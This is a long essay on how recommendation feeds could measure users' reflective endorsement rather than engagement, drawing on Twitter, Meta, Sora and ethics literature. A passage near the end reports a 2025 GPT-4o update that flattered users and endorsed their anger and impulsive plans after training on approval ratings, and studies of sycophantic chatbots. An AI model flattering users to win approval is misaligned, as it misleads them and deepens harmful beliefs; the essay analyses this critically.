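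Always siding with the earlier self would rule out some good changes. A boy brought up to despise foreigners might have resisted the books and friendships that changed his mind if he had realised their effect. The change was still for the better, and at every stage he could test what he was learning against his own experience. So the earlier self's consent can't always be necessary. But the later self's gratitude can't always be enough either, because it also matters whether the person could question the influence while it was happening.

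Recommendations can help people reflect as well as distort their reflection. Brown describes Ellie House, a BBC journalist who realised that she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify began recommending things with lesbian or bisexual themes. He cites Casey Doyle's worry that people who defer to algorithms about their own minds stop making up their minds for themselves. Brown replies that House used the recommendations to raise a question about herself and then answered it herself, rather than deferring to the algorithms.

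His invented case of Farah, a progressive Muslim living in London, ends worse. She sees a lot of conservative religious content, concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative, and starts to avoid her relatives. Her reasoning was sensible, but the system had shown her that content mainly because of where she lives. Brown argues for recommenders that explain their choices. This would have helped Farah, and it would also help Maya, who can hardly judge how a taste developed if she doesn't know why the clips appeared.

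Learning the cause of a preference will not always change a person's mind. Beth might read a full account of what the dean did and still prefer her new life. But if Maya stopped approving of her anger when she learned that the system had picked the clips to keep her watching, and that several were false, her earlier approval should carry little weight.

### What endorsement can and can't settle

A want doesn't count just because a person endorses it on reflection. She may endorse it only because someone engineered her values or gave her false information. A want can also count without being endorsed. People never reflect on most of what they want, and it would be absurd to ignore Maya's laughter at a joke because she has no opinion about her desire to laugh. The lonely man would benefit from his comedy even on evenings when he disapproves of wanting it.

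A narrower requirement is easier to defend. An operator should not try to give someone a want by a method she would reject if she understood it. This limits what the operator may do, but does not determine which of the person's existing wants matter. The app should not have shamed Maya into running, but now that she loves running, a system that helps her find a good route benefits her.

The requirement should also cover failed attempts. Bonicalzi and colleagues distinguish a person's capacity to govern herself from her right to be treated as someone who can. If Maya sees through the shaming clips and ignores them, she still governs herself, but the operator has treated her as something to exploit. Parents and teachers may be exempt from the requirement, since they sometimes have to shape people who can't yet judge the method. A company that profits from the result has a much weaker claim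 to an exemption.

For other purposes, endorsement is best treated as evidence that other evidence can outweigh. It is strong evidence if Maya knows the relevant facts, gives the same answer on different days, understands what the feed did and has formed her view partly from sources the feed does not control. If she has just finished a three-hour session and most of what she knows about the subject came from that session, her approval is much weaker evidence.

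Used this way, endorsement usually separates opera from outrage, even when the two produce identical scores. Maya would probably keep her love of opera after learning how she acquired it, and she would probably want to lose a habit of rage that rested on falsehoods. But the test depends on how she regards each preference, not on whether opera is better. If another user's anger is well informed and they are proud of it, endorsement supports outrage for them as firmly as it supports opera for Maya, and anyone who still objects will need a different reason.

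## Measuring endorsement in a working feed

An operator can ask a small sample of users a short question about a clip and use their answers to estimate what everyone else would have said. The ranking formula can then include these estimates, which are a closer measure of endorsement than clicks. How close depends on what the operator asks and when.

### From a survey answer to a ranking score

Suppose Maya's app wants to know whether people think its clips are worth their time. It asks about one clip in a thousand, chosen at random, so on a diet of two hundred clips a night she sees the question about once every five nights. Engineers match each answer with what the system knew about the user and the clip, such as the subject, the hour and whether she skipped it. They train a model to predict the answer from this information. The model can then estimate the chance of a "yes" for any user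 and any clip, including the many people who never answer surveys, and the operator adds this estimate to the score:

score = engagement score + (weight of a yes × probability of a yes)

Suppose a comic clip has an engagement score of 0.50 and a 30 per cent chance of a yes, while a clip about mending a bicycle has a score of 0.40 and a 70 per cent chance. If the chance of a yes is given a weight of 0.5 and added to the engagement score, the bicycle clip ranks higher, with 0.75 against 0.65. Below a weight of 0.25, the comic clip ranks higher. The operator has to choose this weight, as with likes and replies.

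The estimate also depends on the behaviour it is meant to correct. Maya and her neighbour both watch from eleven until one, but only Maya wishes she had stopped earlier. If nothing in their records distinguishes them, the model will predict the same answer for both. It learns how people who behave alike tend to answer, which may not be how Maya would.

### Six questions an operator could ask

The wording and timing of the question matter as much as the model. The table's answers are guesses about how Maya would respond after her long evening.

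| Question | Maya's answer | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did you enjoy that clip? (asked at once) | Yes | Pleasure, while she remembers it | The cost of staying up |
| Was it worth your time? (asked at once) | Mostly | A rough comparison with other things she could be doing | The combined effect of two hundred clips |
| Do you want more like this? | Yes | Her taste, as a guide to later choices | Whether she is glad to have that taste |
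| Was that clip worthwhile? (asked days later) | She remembers only a few | Her judgement away from the pull of the moment | Clips that she enjoyed and forgot |
| Do you regret the time you spent? | Yes | Conflict between what she did and what she had planned | What she gained from the evening |
| Is your life better for using this app? | She isn't sure | The effect of the service as a whole | Which clips helped or harmed her |

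Maya's answer to a question about a single clip is easy to use for ranking because it is about that clip. Asking about her life gets closer to what matters, but it is nearly useless for choosing the next item. At two hundred clips a night, she would see about 36,000 in six months, and one answer can't show which of them affected her life. The operator could still use such answers to compare two versions of the whole app.

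Regret comes closest to measuring the conflict between momentary wants and considered preferences, but an operator could reduce it just by making the feed too dull to use. Regret can also be misplaced, as it would be for a man whose parents taught him that entertainment is idleness.

None of these questions covers how the user came to want what she wants. Maya could answer all six favourably about her running clips without realising that the early ones worked by making her ashamed of her body. To learn whether she endorses that process, the operator would first have to tell her about it.

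### Twitter users on their own timelines

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a feed built on engagement shows people what they say they want. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm had chosen for them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. They mixed the two sets in random order and asked about every tweet, including whether the person wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter.

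Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm than with a chronological timeline. But the people Milli and colleagues surveyed preferred the algorithm's tweets by only 0.06 standard deviations, and they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the chronological timeline. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a tweet chosen by the algorithm would be rated higher than a chronological one about 52 times in 100, or about 45 times in 100 if both tweets were political.

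The tweets the algorithm selected expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations. Its political tweets were more hostile to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations, and left readers feeling worse about those opponents, by 0.17. The comparison accounts for whom users chose to follow, so the algorithm added anger beyond what those choices brought in. The true effect could be larger, because a feed can also influence whom people follow and what others post.

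The researchers then simulated a timeline based on stated preferences. They scored each of a person's roughly twenty tweets as 1 if she wanted more like it, 0 if she was indifferent and −1 if she did not, and kept the ten with the highest scores. This timeline contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than the algorithm's choices, and its political tweets were less partisan and less hostile.

However, most of the improvement in the political tweets came from removing posts by the other side. The new timeline had fewer attacks on the reader's own political group but about as many on the reader's opponents. It also didn't significantly change how people felt about either group, compared with the algorithm's timeline. Readers apparently objected to hostility mainly when aimed at people like them. Milli and colleagues suggest that favouring one's own political side may be partly a deliberate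 preference, not just an impulse that engagement algorithms exploit. If so, asking people to reflect won't necessarily remove it.

When several tweets in the simulation had the same stated-preference score, the researchers favored those that didn't express hostility to the other side, instead of choosing at random. This greatly reduced hostile content without increasing the share of tweets from the reader's own side. But this rule didn't come from users' answers, so somebody had to decide that less hostility was better.

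The simulation was exploratory, and nobody used the new timeline. It could draw on only about twenty tweets per person, half of which the engagement algorithm had already picked, so there were few chances to include a civil post from an opponent. Milli and colleagues also mention a Facebook study in which ranking by stated preferences reduced people's exposure to their own racial or religious group, so the slant towards one's own side may be particular to politics. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. The comparison between the algorithm and the chronological timeline is more reliable, because the team registered its analysis in advance.

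### Asking people whether they will come back

*Retentive Relevance*, by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, reports a live test from inside Meta, which employed all eight authors. The test compared three survey questions that users of a large social media platform saw immediately after a video in its feed. The surveys ran in 18 countries between December 2024 and January 2025.

| Question | Answers | Accuracy in predicting next-day return |
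|---|---|---|
| No survey answer | | 78.0% |
| How likely are you to return to view more posts like this? | 63,708 | 83.0% |
| To what extent does this video match your interests? | 58,872 | 78.2% |
| Was this video worth your time? | 76,263 | 78.0% |

The last column shows how often a model correctly predicted whether someone would return to watch videos the next day. The model already had extensive data on each user's behaviour, and only answers to the question about returning significantly improved its predictions. For people with little history on the platform, these answers raised accuracy from 73 to 76 per cent.

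The team then trained a second model to predict how users would answer the question about returning, and used it to adjust the ranking. Clips with a predicted chance of a positive answer above 0.76 received a fixed bonus. Clips below 0.38 lost points in proportion to the shortfall, and those in between kept their original scores.

Suppose the bonus is 0.05 and the penalty is half the shortfall. A clip that starts at 0.50 with a predicted chance of 0.20 loses half of 0.18, which leaves it with 0.41. Another that starts at 0.44 with a chance of 0.80 rises to 0.49 and overtakes it. The lower threshold was fairly loose. The team aimed for 60 per cent precision, which means that about four in ten of the clips it marked down would have received a positive answer. (The training data left out neutral answers.)

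In a 14-day live experiment, reports of content fell by 1.36 per cent and "not interested" responses by 2.6 per cent. Likes rose by 0.169 per cent, and sessions per user rose by 0.030 per cent, about one extra session for every 3,300. (The paper calls these changes both percentages and percentage points, but only percentages make sense for a count of sessions.) The fall in complaints is good evidence that a survey can help a feed avoid things people dislike. The increase in sessions is barely distinguishable from zero, since its margin of error is 0.026, and even a large increase wouldn't show that people were better off.

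The question about returning measures what users expect to do, not whether they approve of it. Maya might truthfully answer "very likely" at one in the morning because she knows her habits, even though she wishes they were different. Someone addicted to the app could give the same answer every time. The survey could therefore help an operator keep people in a habit they would like to break, and this would appear as a success in the operator's own figures.

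Users' answers about whether a video was worth their time did not help predict whether they came back the next day. A company aiming for retention therefore has good reason to drop the question, but anyone interested in endorsement has reason to keep it. If people return whether or not the videos were worth their time, the answers reflect something that return visits don't. We can't tell from this study whether this is welfare, a passing mood or noise. Bakhshi and colleagues didn't test a ranking based on the question, and they acknowledge that their short experiment can't establish long-term value to users.

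### Later answers and outside checks

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's policy brief *Long-Term User Value* (2025) recommends that platforms aim for people's deliberate, forward-looking preferences. It regards the choices people make through settings and controls as the best evidence of these preferences, but only a fraction of users touch them. Platforms can also look at whom people follow, survey a sample of users, or predict answers for everyone else. They could also convene a small group of users to deliberate at length about what the feed should do, then apply the group's conclusions to everyone.

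The brief usefully limits prediction by allowing an operator to extrapolate from what people have said, but not to claim to serve their long-term preferences based on ambiguous behaviour alone. By this standard, Meta's prediction at least starts from something people said, though they said only that they would return. Follow lists are weaker evidence than they appear, since X's algorithm led people to follow accounts that they kept following after it was switched off.

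The institute also suggests that outsiders survey users about regret and loss of self-control. If many users report either, the feed is probably failing them, even if the operator's own data look good. The operator can't easily tune its system to the answers of an outside survey. But the survey doesn't identify which clips were at fault, so it works better as a check on the feed than as an input to it.

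Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026), a research note, describes a recommender that asks people to rate content a few days after they saw it and occasionally interviews them in more depth. It would also learn what people are naturally drawn to, which items led them to other worthwhile things, and when they would have endorsed taking a walk or a nap instead. The interviews would help the system interpret the data that is easier to collect and more plentiful.

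In the interview, Maya might explain that she enjoys the comic clips, doesn't mind an hour of them on Fridays and dreads Mondays after a late night. A model could learn from this to treat the same clip differently on Friday and Sunday. A delayed rating alone would show only that her opinion of some clips had fallen.

The note is rough by its own description and reports no test of the design. Forethought points out that people may struggle to judge which content was useful to them, and that a good system may need a lot of data that only a good system can collect. Waiting to survey people can also bias the results, because those who answer on Thursday about Monday's clips may be the ones who liked them enough to remember them. Platforms that sell advertising lose money, at least for a while, if the answers lead them to show people less. Forethought hopes that users will prefer such a system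 enough to install filters on top of existing feeds or move to new ones.

### The test OpenAI set for Sora

On 30 September 2025, OpenAI launched Sora, an app for making short AI-generated videos and watching other people's in a personalised feed, and announced a much broader test of endorsement. Altman wrote in *Sora 2*, a post on his personal blog, that most users, looking back over six months, should feel that their lives were better than they would have been without the app. If they didn't, OpenAI would make significant changes, and if those failed it would close the service.

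The test had several merits. It asked about people's lives rather than single videos, it compared life with the app to life without it, and the company said in advance what it would do if the answer was bad. But in the same post, the company promised to help people who "truly just want to doom scroll and be angry". A user who accepted that offer might well say six months later that her life was worse. The Decoder's *Sam Altman says OpenAI would shut down Sora app* argued that the offer put responsibility back on users, much as other platforms do.

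Altman has since described such a conflict in himself. According to tportal's *Altman priznao da se 'navukao' na TikTok*, he started using TikTok to learn from it while OpenAI was building Sora, and one Saturday he scrolled for about three hours. He said he knew it was bad for him but really enjoyed it at the time. He eventually deleted the app. A feed that relied on his stated enjoyment that afternoon would have kept showing him videos.

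OpenAI's *The Sora feed philosophy* (2026) is the closest thing to a public description of how Sora chose videos. Its examples of ranking signals include views, likes, comments, remixes and requests to see less of something, but not survey answers. Its principles don't include the six-month test either. The list of signals may be incomplete, and Altman had written that OpenAI was periodically checking the app's effect on users' mood and well-being. OpenAI does not appear to have published results from either those checks or the six-month test.

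OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it would close Sora, and the product became unavailable on 26 April. The first members of the public to use the app would have reached six months on 30 March, so none of them could look back on six months of use when the closure was announced. The reasons OpenAI gave were unrelated to the test. CNN's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video app just months after launch* (2026) reports that the company wanted to focus on other priorities and had to make trade-offs about products with high computing costs. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) describes an effort to simplify its range of products. Forbes had estimated that Sora's videos cost $15 million a day, according to Semafor's *OpenAI shuts down Sora gaming app* (2026).

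The headline of *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* (Constantin, 2026) implies that OpenAI closed Sora because it was addictive, but the article's summary says the app used too much computing power. Sora's monthly downloads fell from about 3.3 million in November to 1.1 million in February, according to figures from the analytics firm Appfigures in iAfrica's *OpenAI Shuts Down Sora Social App After Six Months*. But downloads don't measure how many people stopped using the app or how they felt about it. The closure is therefore no evidence that Sora failed its test, or that a company would act on such a failure.

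### What a majority can hide

Even a company that ran the test faithfully could reach the wrong conclusion, because a majority test measures how many people gain but not how much they gain. The table shows two hypothetical services, with gains and losses in the same units.

| Service | Users who gain | Users who lose | Majority test | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% gain 1 | 40% lose 3 | Passes | −0.6 |
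| B | 40% gain 5 | 60% lose 1 | Fails | +1.4 |

Service A passes although it does more harm than good. For most users it might be a pleasant way to spend ten minutes, while for the rest it replaces sleep or time with friends. Service B fails although a minority benefits greatly and the others lose little. The problem with using an average is that it assumes we can compare one person's loss with another's gain. An operator that doubts this could still ask people how much better or worse off they are, and publish the share who say "much worse".

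The result also depends on whom the operator counts as a user. Suppose 1,000 people join a service and 400 quit within six months. Of the 600 who remain, 360 say their lives are better, so the service passes with 60 per cent. If only 100 of those who quit would say the same, the figure for everyone who joined is 46 per cent, and the service fails.

Surveying only current users can reward an operator for driving people away. If 100 of the 240 dissatisfied users left, the approval rate among the rest would rise from 60 to 72 per cent without the app improving for anyone who stayed. So an operator has to follow up with people who quit, but it shouldn't assume they were all unhappy. A woman who used Sora for a week to make a film for her father's birthday, and then deleted it, may think it only did her good.

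Everyone who answers also has to guess how the last six months would have gone without the app. Maya might credit it with cheering her up during a bad winter, not realizing that without it she would have joined a choir. Researchers can study what happens without a service by paying some users to stop and comparing them with similar people who keep using it. When Allcott and others did this with Facebook and Instagram, they found that leaving produced small average gains in well-being. Such experiments can test a belief about a service's effects on which people's endorsement depends, but they don't measure the endorsement itself.

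### When the rating becomes the target

Goodhart's law applies to survey answers as much as to clicks, and part of the reason is statistical. Suppose clips typically differ in true worth by about one point, and predicted ratings are typically off by about one point. The errors cancel out across all clips, but a system that picks the clip with the highest predicted rating out of a hundred will tend to pick one whose rating is too high. If true worth and prediction error both follow a bell curve, the chosen clip's predicted rating will be about 3.5 points above average, while its true worth will be only about 1.8 points above. The user still gets a better clip than she would by chance, but the gain is about half what the operator's figures show.

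The damage is worse when training can strengthen the cause of the error, as it can with flattery. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and began to withdraw the update within days because it flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes made at the same time had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check, so it couldn't attribute the whole effect to the ratings.

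The update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a launch specifically measured flattery, and the company released the update. The ratings correctly showed that people liked the individual replies, just as Maya liked the individual clips.

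Experiments suggest that this isn't limited to one update. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, by Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025), reports two experiments with about 1,600 people, some of whom talked to a chatbot about a conflict from their own lives. Participants who got flattering responses became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated those responses as higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

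That last result is a problem for a survey like Meta's, because a question about whether people will return would also have favoured the flattering chatbot. Asking a few days later might not help either, because a woman who has become surer that her sister started a quarrel may still be sure then, and may be grateful to the chatbot for seeing it. She would need information that the conversation left out, such as how her sister remembers the quarrel.

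A feed can flatter people by choosing clips that tell them they are right. The timeline that Milli and colleagues built from stated preferences did something like this without any training, since it dropped posts by readers' opponents and kept posts attacking those opponents. A system trained for months on those stated preferences could get better at finding such posts. Nobody has shown that this happens on a real feed, but Williams and colleagues showed that it can happen quickly with a chatbot by training models on simulated users' approval.

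### Which safeguards help

The evidence best supports using surveys to make modest adjustments to an existing score. The Meta experiment used predicted survey answers this way, and the clearest effect was a reduction in what people complained about. Limiting the adjustment also limits what the system can gain by exploiting errors in the prediction. But the experiment lasted two weeks, which may be too short for such exploitation to appear, and the rest of the score was still based on engagement.

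Random sampling is also well supported. Meta's survey could appear after any video, including those that users had skipped. Asking only people who finished a video would have missed much of the disapproval the researchers wanted to measure. They also weighted the answers so that the people who replied resembled those who didn't in age, region and activity, but weighting can't correct for differences that nobody recorded, such as whether someone was too tired or ashamed to answer.

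An operator should also keep at least one measure that the feed isn't trained on. For example, it could train the feed on ratings of whether clips were worth people's time, and separately ask a random group each month whether they regret the hours they spent. If both the ratings and the regret rise, the system has probably learned to please people in the moment. The ChatGPT episode supports a separate check, because the testers' unease was a better guide than the ratings. It also suggests that a bad result on that check should be able to stop a release. OpenAI said afterwards that it would treat problems such as flattery as reasons to block a launch, even when its ratings and A/B tests looked good.

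An average rating can hide the users an app is harming. Suppose everyone rates an app 4.5 out of 5. After an update, 98 per cent of users rate it 4.6, and the other 2 per cent, who have begun to lose sleep or quarrel with their families, rate it 1.5. The average rises to 4.54. An operator that looked at the lowest ratings would see the problem, if those users were still giving ratings. But the vulnerable users in the simulations by Williams and colleagues approved of the encouragement that harmed them, so they would have rated the app highly. To find people like them, the operator would need evidence that doesn't depend on their approval, such as in-depth interviews or independent reviews of their conversations.

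## The interests of people other than the user

Even a careful survey of users leaves out people who never open the app but have to live with what it shows. Suppose a man called Daniel bursts into tears at a bus station after losing his job. A stranger films him, someone sets the film to music, and an app shows it to 10,000 people in his town, who find it very funny. A week later, knowing why he was crying and how the app picked the clip, they are still glad they saw it and want to see more like it. Daniel has stopped going to the shops because people hum the tune at him.

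He doesn't use the app, so a survey of its users would miss him. If he did use it, his objection would be one answer among 10,001. Users might still enjoy the clip after thinking about it properly, because a person can be calm, consistent and well informed without being kind. So a feed that every user endorses on reflection can still wrong somebody.

### Who else a feed affects

*Ethical Aspects of Multi-stakeholder Recommendation Systems* (Milano, Taddeo and Floridi) divides the parties to a recommendation into users, item providers, the system and society. *Recommending With, Not For* (Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues, 2025) also mentions an item's subjects, the people it discusses, such as Daniel.

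Musicians, writers and other creators need the system to show their work to people who might like it. Milano and colleagues point out that the many famous artists on Spotify make it harder for newcomers to find an audience. A listener may be content with the artists she already knows, while a singer she would have liked just as much gives up for lack of listeners.

Users also affect each other. The best song for one listener tonight may be the one the system is surest she will enjoy. But if the system never plays songs it is unsure listeners will like, it can't learn which new songs are good, and other people's recommendations will suffer. Some listeners therefore have to hear a few songs they don't like so that others get better recommendations.

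A service can help or harm members of the public who never use it. Milano and colleagues give the examples of a wildlife reserve beside a route that an app often recommends, and of a population that loses herd immunity because vaccine misinformation spreads on a social platform. The operator also needs to stay in business, and this can conflict with the user's interests, since a dating service may lose a customer if it finds her a perfect match.

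Milano and colleagues distinguish effects on people's utility from effects on their rights. A poor recommendation reduces a user's enjoyment, whereas a leak of sensitive information threatens her right to privacy. Daniel's complaint seems closer to one about rights, because he would still have it even if someone could show that 10,000 people's laughter outweighed his misery.

### Preferences about other people's lives

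In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, which are about one's own life, such as Maya's wish to hear a song, from external preferences, which are about other people's lives, such as wanting Daniel to be a laughing stock or wanting supporters of a rival party to have less of a say. He argued that a government trying to satisfy as many preferences as possible should leave out the external ones.

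Dworkin begins by explaining that such a policy is attractive because it counts everyone equally. He imagined a town choosing between a swimming pool and a theatre. Suppose that 40 residents want to swim, 45 want to see plays, and 15 would use neither but prefer the pool because they admire athletes. The pool wins by 55 to 45, although more people would use the theatre. Dworkin called this a form of double counting, because the swimmers benefit once from their own preferences and again from those of their admirers. Hostile preferences have a worse effect. If many healthy people are racists and want a scarce medicine to go to a white patient when a black patient needs it more, counting their wishes could leave the black patient untreated because other people think less of him.

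H. L. A. Hart objected that such a vote counts each swimmer and each admirer only once, and that ignoring the admirers would be a failure to treat them as equals. Dworkin later replied with the case of Sarah, whom many people love so much that they want her preferences to count double. If the town gives weight to that wish, Sarah gets more than an equal share, and the town has abandoned the principle that led it to count preferences. The reply is convincing about people who want someone's interests to count for more or less than other people's, but less so about the admirers, who may simply like the idea of a town with a pool.

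The economist John Harsanyi proposed a narrower filter in an essay published the same year, *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour*. He believed that a person's own preferences are the ultimate standard of what is good for him, but he excluded preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice when adding up everyone's preferences. He thought that we have reason to satisfy other people's preferences because we wish them well, and that wishing one person well can't oblige us to help him hurt another. A malicious person still belongs to the moral community, and his other preferences, such as a wish for a good night's sleep, count as much as anyone's.

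The two filters treat kind wishes differently. Someone who wants a report on a famine to reach more people, so that they will send money, has an external preference. Dworkin would leave this preference out of the sum, while Harsanyi has no objection to including it. Dworkin would still count the hungry people's own need for food.

Neither filter is easy to apply to a log of what people watched. Someone who watches the clip of Daniel wants to be amused, which is a preference about her own evening, but part of her amusement comes from his humiliation. Dworkin recognised that personal preferences often depend on external ones in this way. Asking people what they want won't reliably remove the hostility either. The timeline that Milli and colleagues built from Twitter users' stated preferences still included attacks on those users' political opponents.

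One objection to excluding malicious wants is that people turned to preferences to avoid judging whose wants are good. To exclude them, an operator has to decide what counts as malice. A clip that mocks a minister for lying could be spiteful or a public service, and a worker's resentment of his employer may be justified. A company that disliked criticism could use the rule to suppress it by calling it malicious. It might also start excluding wants it considered merely stupid.

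Dworkin and Harsanyi could answer that the preference view always contained a moral judgement, that each person's good matters equally. Their filters apply that judgement to the preferences themselves. They don't rank opera above comedy, so they don't permit an operator to discard frivolous wants. This seems right in principle, though somebody still has to classify the clips and will sometimes get it wrong. An operator could avoid some guesswork by looking at the person on the screen instead of the audience's motives. Daniel is a private citizen who never agreed to the filming and is suffering because of it, and the operator can establish all this without deciding why people laughed.

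### Adding up the interests

Multistakeholder recommendation is engineers' term for trying to serve several of these parties at once. The simplest such system ranks items by a weighted sum, as X does, but each term is the benefit to one party, such as users or creators, rather than the chance that the user will take a particular action.

Milano and colleagues argue that the field takes its method from neoclassical welfare economics, which treats each party as having a utility and judges outcomes by how well they satisfy everyone's utilities. They say that even the older aim of finding good items for one user is conceptually close to revealed preference.

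Multistakeholder design has the advantage of making trade-offs explicit. Online shops often promote slow-selling products above ones the customer is more likely to want. This is a bias if only the customer's interests count. A multistakeholder design can list selling those products as an interest of the shop and give it a weight that people can debate.

It also faces the old problem in welfare economics of comparing one party's gain with another's loss. The designer must decide how many minutes of a listener's pleasure are worth one new singer's first audience, and data about either cannot settle this. The sum also includes only the parties someone thought to measure, so it can leave out people like Daniel, who leaves no clicks. Ekstrand and colleagues complain that designers usually remain the judges of what is good for everybody else, and they want users, creators and others affected by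 a system to help design and evaluate it.

Even when everyone agrees on the measurements, different ways of combining them lead to different choices of what to show. Suppose an app can show one clip to six people, three who support the Red party and three who support the Blue. Each person would rate the clip out of ten, and a rating of six or more counts as approval.

| Clip | Red supporters | Blue supporters | Total | Lowest rating | Approvals |
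|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketch mocking the Blue candidate | 10, 10, 10 | 3, 3, 3 | 39 | 3 | 3 Red, 0 Blue |
| Weather forecast | 5, 5, 5 | 5, 5, 5 | 30 | 5 | None |
| Neighbours clearing up after a flood | 8, 8, 2 | 8, 8, 2 | 36 | 2 | 2 Red, 2 Blue |

A system that maximises total satisfaction shows the sketch. One that protects the worst-off viewer shows the forecast, although nobody likes it much. One that requires approval from a majority in each party shows the flood clip.

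Each rule has a drawback. Under the first, three delighted people can outweigh three annoyed ones. The second can fill a feed with forecasts, because one person's dislike is enough to exclude anything better. Two people gave the flood clip a 2, perhaps because they lost their homes in the flood, and the third rule disregards their reasonable objection because it is unrelated to party.

Filtering out hostile preferences would also change the result. Suppose four of the ten points that each Red supporter gives the sketch come from the thought of Blue supporters squirming. Removing those points cuts the sketch's total from 39 to 27, which leaves the flood clip with the highest total.

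### Staying on an app and wishing it gone

So far, each person's rating has depended only on what she sees, but on a social network it also depends on what everyone else is doing. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) studied students who might use TikTok or Instagram mainly because their friends do. Their later policy brief, *Product market traps in social media* (2026), reports the results for more than 1,000 American college students.

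The researchers first asked how much a student would need to be paid to deactivate her account for four weeks while everyone else kept theirs. To give her a reason to answer honestly, they told her that they would later draw a sum at random and offer it to her only if her answers implied she would accept. They then asked how much she would want if other participants at her university were also being asked to deactivate, and finally how much she would pay, or need to be paid, for all of them to deactivate together.

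| Average among users of each app, for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed when others are also asked to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Sum offered for everyone taking part to leave | $24 | $6 |

In the first two rows, the students want money to give up the app, and in the third they would pay to be rid of it. When the researchers included students who didn't use the apps, the average offers rose to $43 and $9.

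The answers are consistent because they compare different things. Take a student whose answers match the TikTok averages, and let her well-being, in dollars, be 0 if nobody on campus has the app. If everybody has it, including her, she is at −24. If everybody has it except her, she misses the jokes and the invitations and is at −79. She needs $55 to leave while everyone else stays, the difference between −24 and −79, but she would pay $24 to have everyone leave, including herself. An operator who looked only at her reluctance to leave would conclude that the app was worth $55 a month to her, even though it has made her worse off.

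Unlike Maya at one in the morning, a student in this position may have perfect self-control and be making the best decision open to her. A daily limit would not help her much, because she needs other people to leave too. The trap also complicates OpenAI's six-month test for Sora, because someone in it might say her life was better than if she alone had gone without the app, but worse than if nobody had it.

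Some of the users who offered money may not have been trapped. Among those who wished the platform did not exist, 76 per cent on Instagram but only 40 per cent on TikTok gave fear of missing out as their main reason for staying. Others mentioned entertainment, information or addiction. The sums also don't show whether a student was paying for her own sake. She might have offered money because she thought TikTok was bad for her classmates, and Dworkin would exclude that as an external preference.

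Different questions also gave different majorities. About 60 per cent of TikTok's users put a negative value on having it on campus, but only 33 per cent said they would prefer a world without it when the researchers asked directly. For Instagram, 46 per cent put a negative value on it and 57 per cent said they would prefer a world without it. As a check, the researchers asked the same direct question about a maps app, and 5 per cent of participants preferred a world without it. Bursztyn and colleagues acknowledge that college students don't represent all users. Still, the change of sign between leaving alone and leaving together is hard to explain if staying on an app shows that people are glad it exists.

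### Ranking by agreement across groups

The rule that chose the flood clip has a counterpart in practice, known as bridging-based ranking. It favours items that people who usually disagree both approve of. X's Community Notes, in which volunteers attach corrections to misleading posts and rate each other's notes, is the best-known example. Leaving out terms for the average rating and for how generous each rater is, its model works like this:

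predicted rating = note's general helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

The model infers people's viewpoints from patterns of agreement, so nobody has to state their politics. It then scores notes by the first term, the part of their support that viewpoint doesn't explain.

Suppose 90 raters have a viewpoint of 1 and ten have a viewpoint of −1. A partisan note with a helpfulness of 0.1 and a slant of 0.8 gets 0.9 from the majority and −0.7 from the minority, for an average of 0.74. A fairer note with a helpfulness of 0.5 and a slant of 0.1 gets 0.6 and 0.4, for an average of 0.58. A simple average therefore ranks the partisan note first, while the bridging rule ranks the fairer one first because its helpfulness is 0.5 rather than 0.1. A feed could treat likes the same way, so that a large group couldn't push up a post just by outnumbering its opponents.

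The rule would hold back many attacks on either side, since the targets would rarely approve. But it protects only people whose disapproval follows the division the model has found. Red and Blue supporters might both enjoy the clip of Daniel. They might also agree on something false, or both dislike an accurate report about how their town treats a small minority. So approval from both groups suggests that a post won't set them against each other, but it is poor evidence that the post is true or fair to a third party.

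### Reordering real feeds

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested a simpler approach, moving hostile posts down the feed. *Science* published the study under a new title on 27 November 2025, according to Northeastern Global News' *New research reveals algorithms’ hidden political power*. The researchers recruited 1,256 American users of X in the summer of 2024 and gave them a browser extension that could reorder their feeds. A language model scored each political post on eight signs of hostility to the other party or to democracy, such as support for political violence. Posts showing at least four of these signs made up about a tenth of what participants saw.

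The extension changed nothing for three days, then for a week it moved such posts down for one group and inserted more of them for another. The researchers asked everyone how warmly they felt towards the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100. Compared with control groups, people who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.1 points warmer, and people who saw more were 2.5 points colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to about three years of the long-term trend in the United States, although given the margin of error, the first could be anywhere from almost nothing to 4 points.

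In short surveys inside the feed, the calmer version reduced anger by about 5 points out of 100 and sadness by about 4. Neither effect was detectable in the survey after the experiment. Nearly three-quarters of participants said the extension had made no difference to their experience. In the 2024 version of the paper, time on X and rates of liking and reposting did not change significantly. However, The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, an article about the published version, reports that people with calmer feeds spent less time there. None of these outcomes directly measures satisfaction, but people who feel less angry and notice nothing wrong are probably not much less satisfied.

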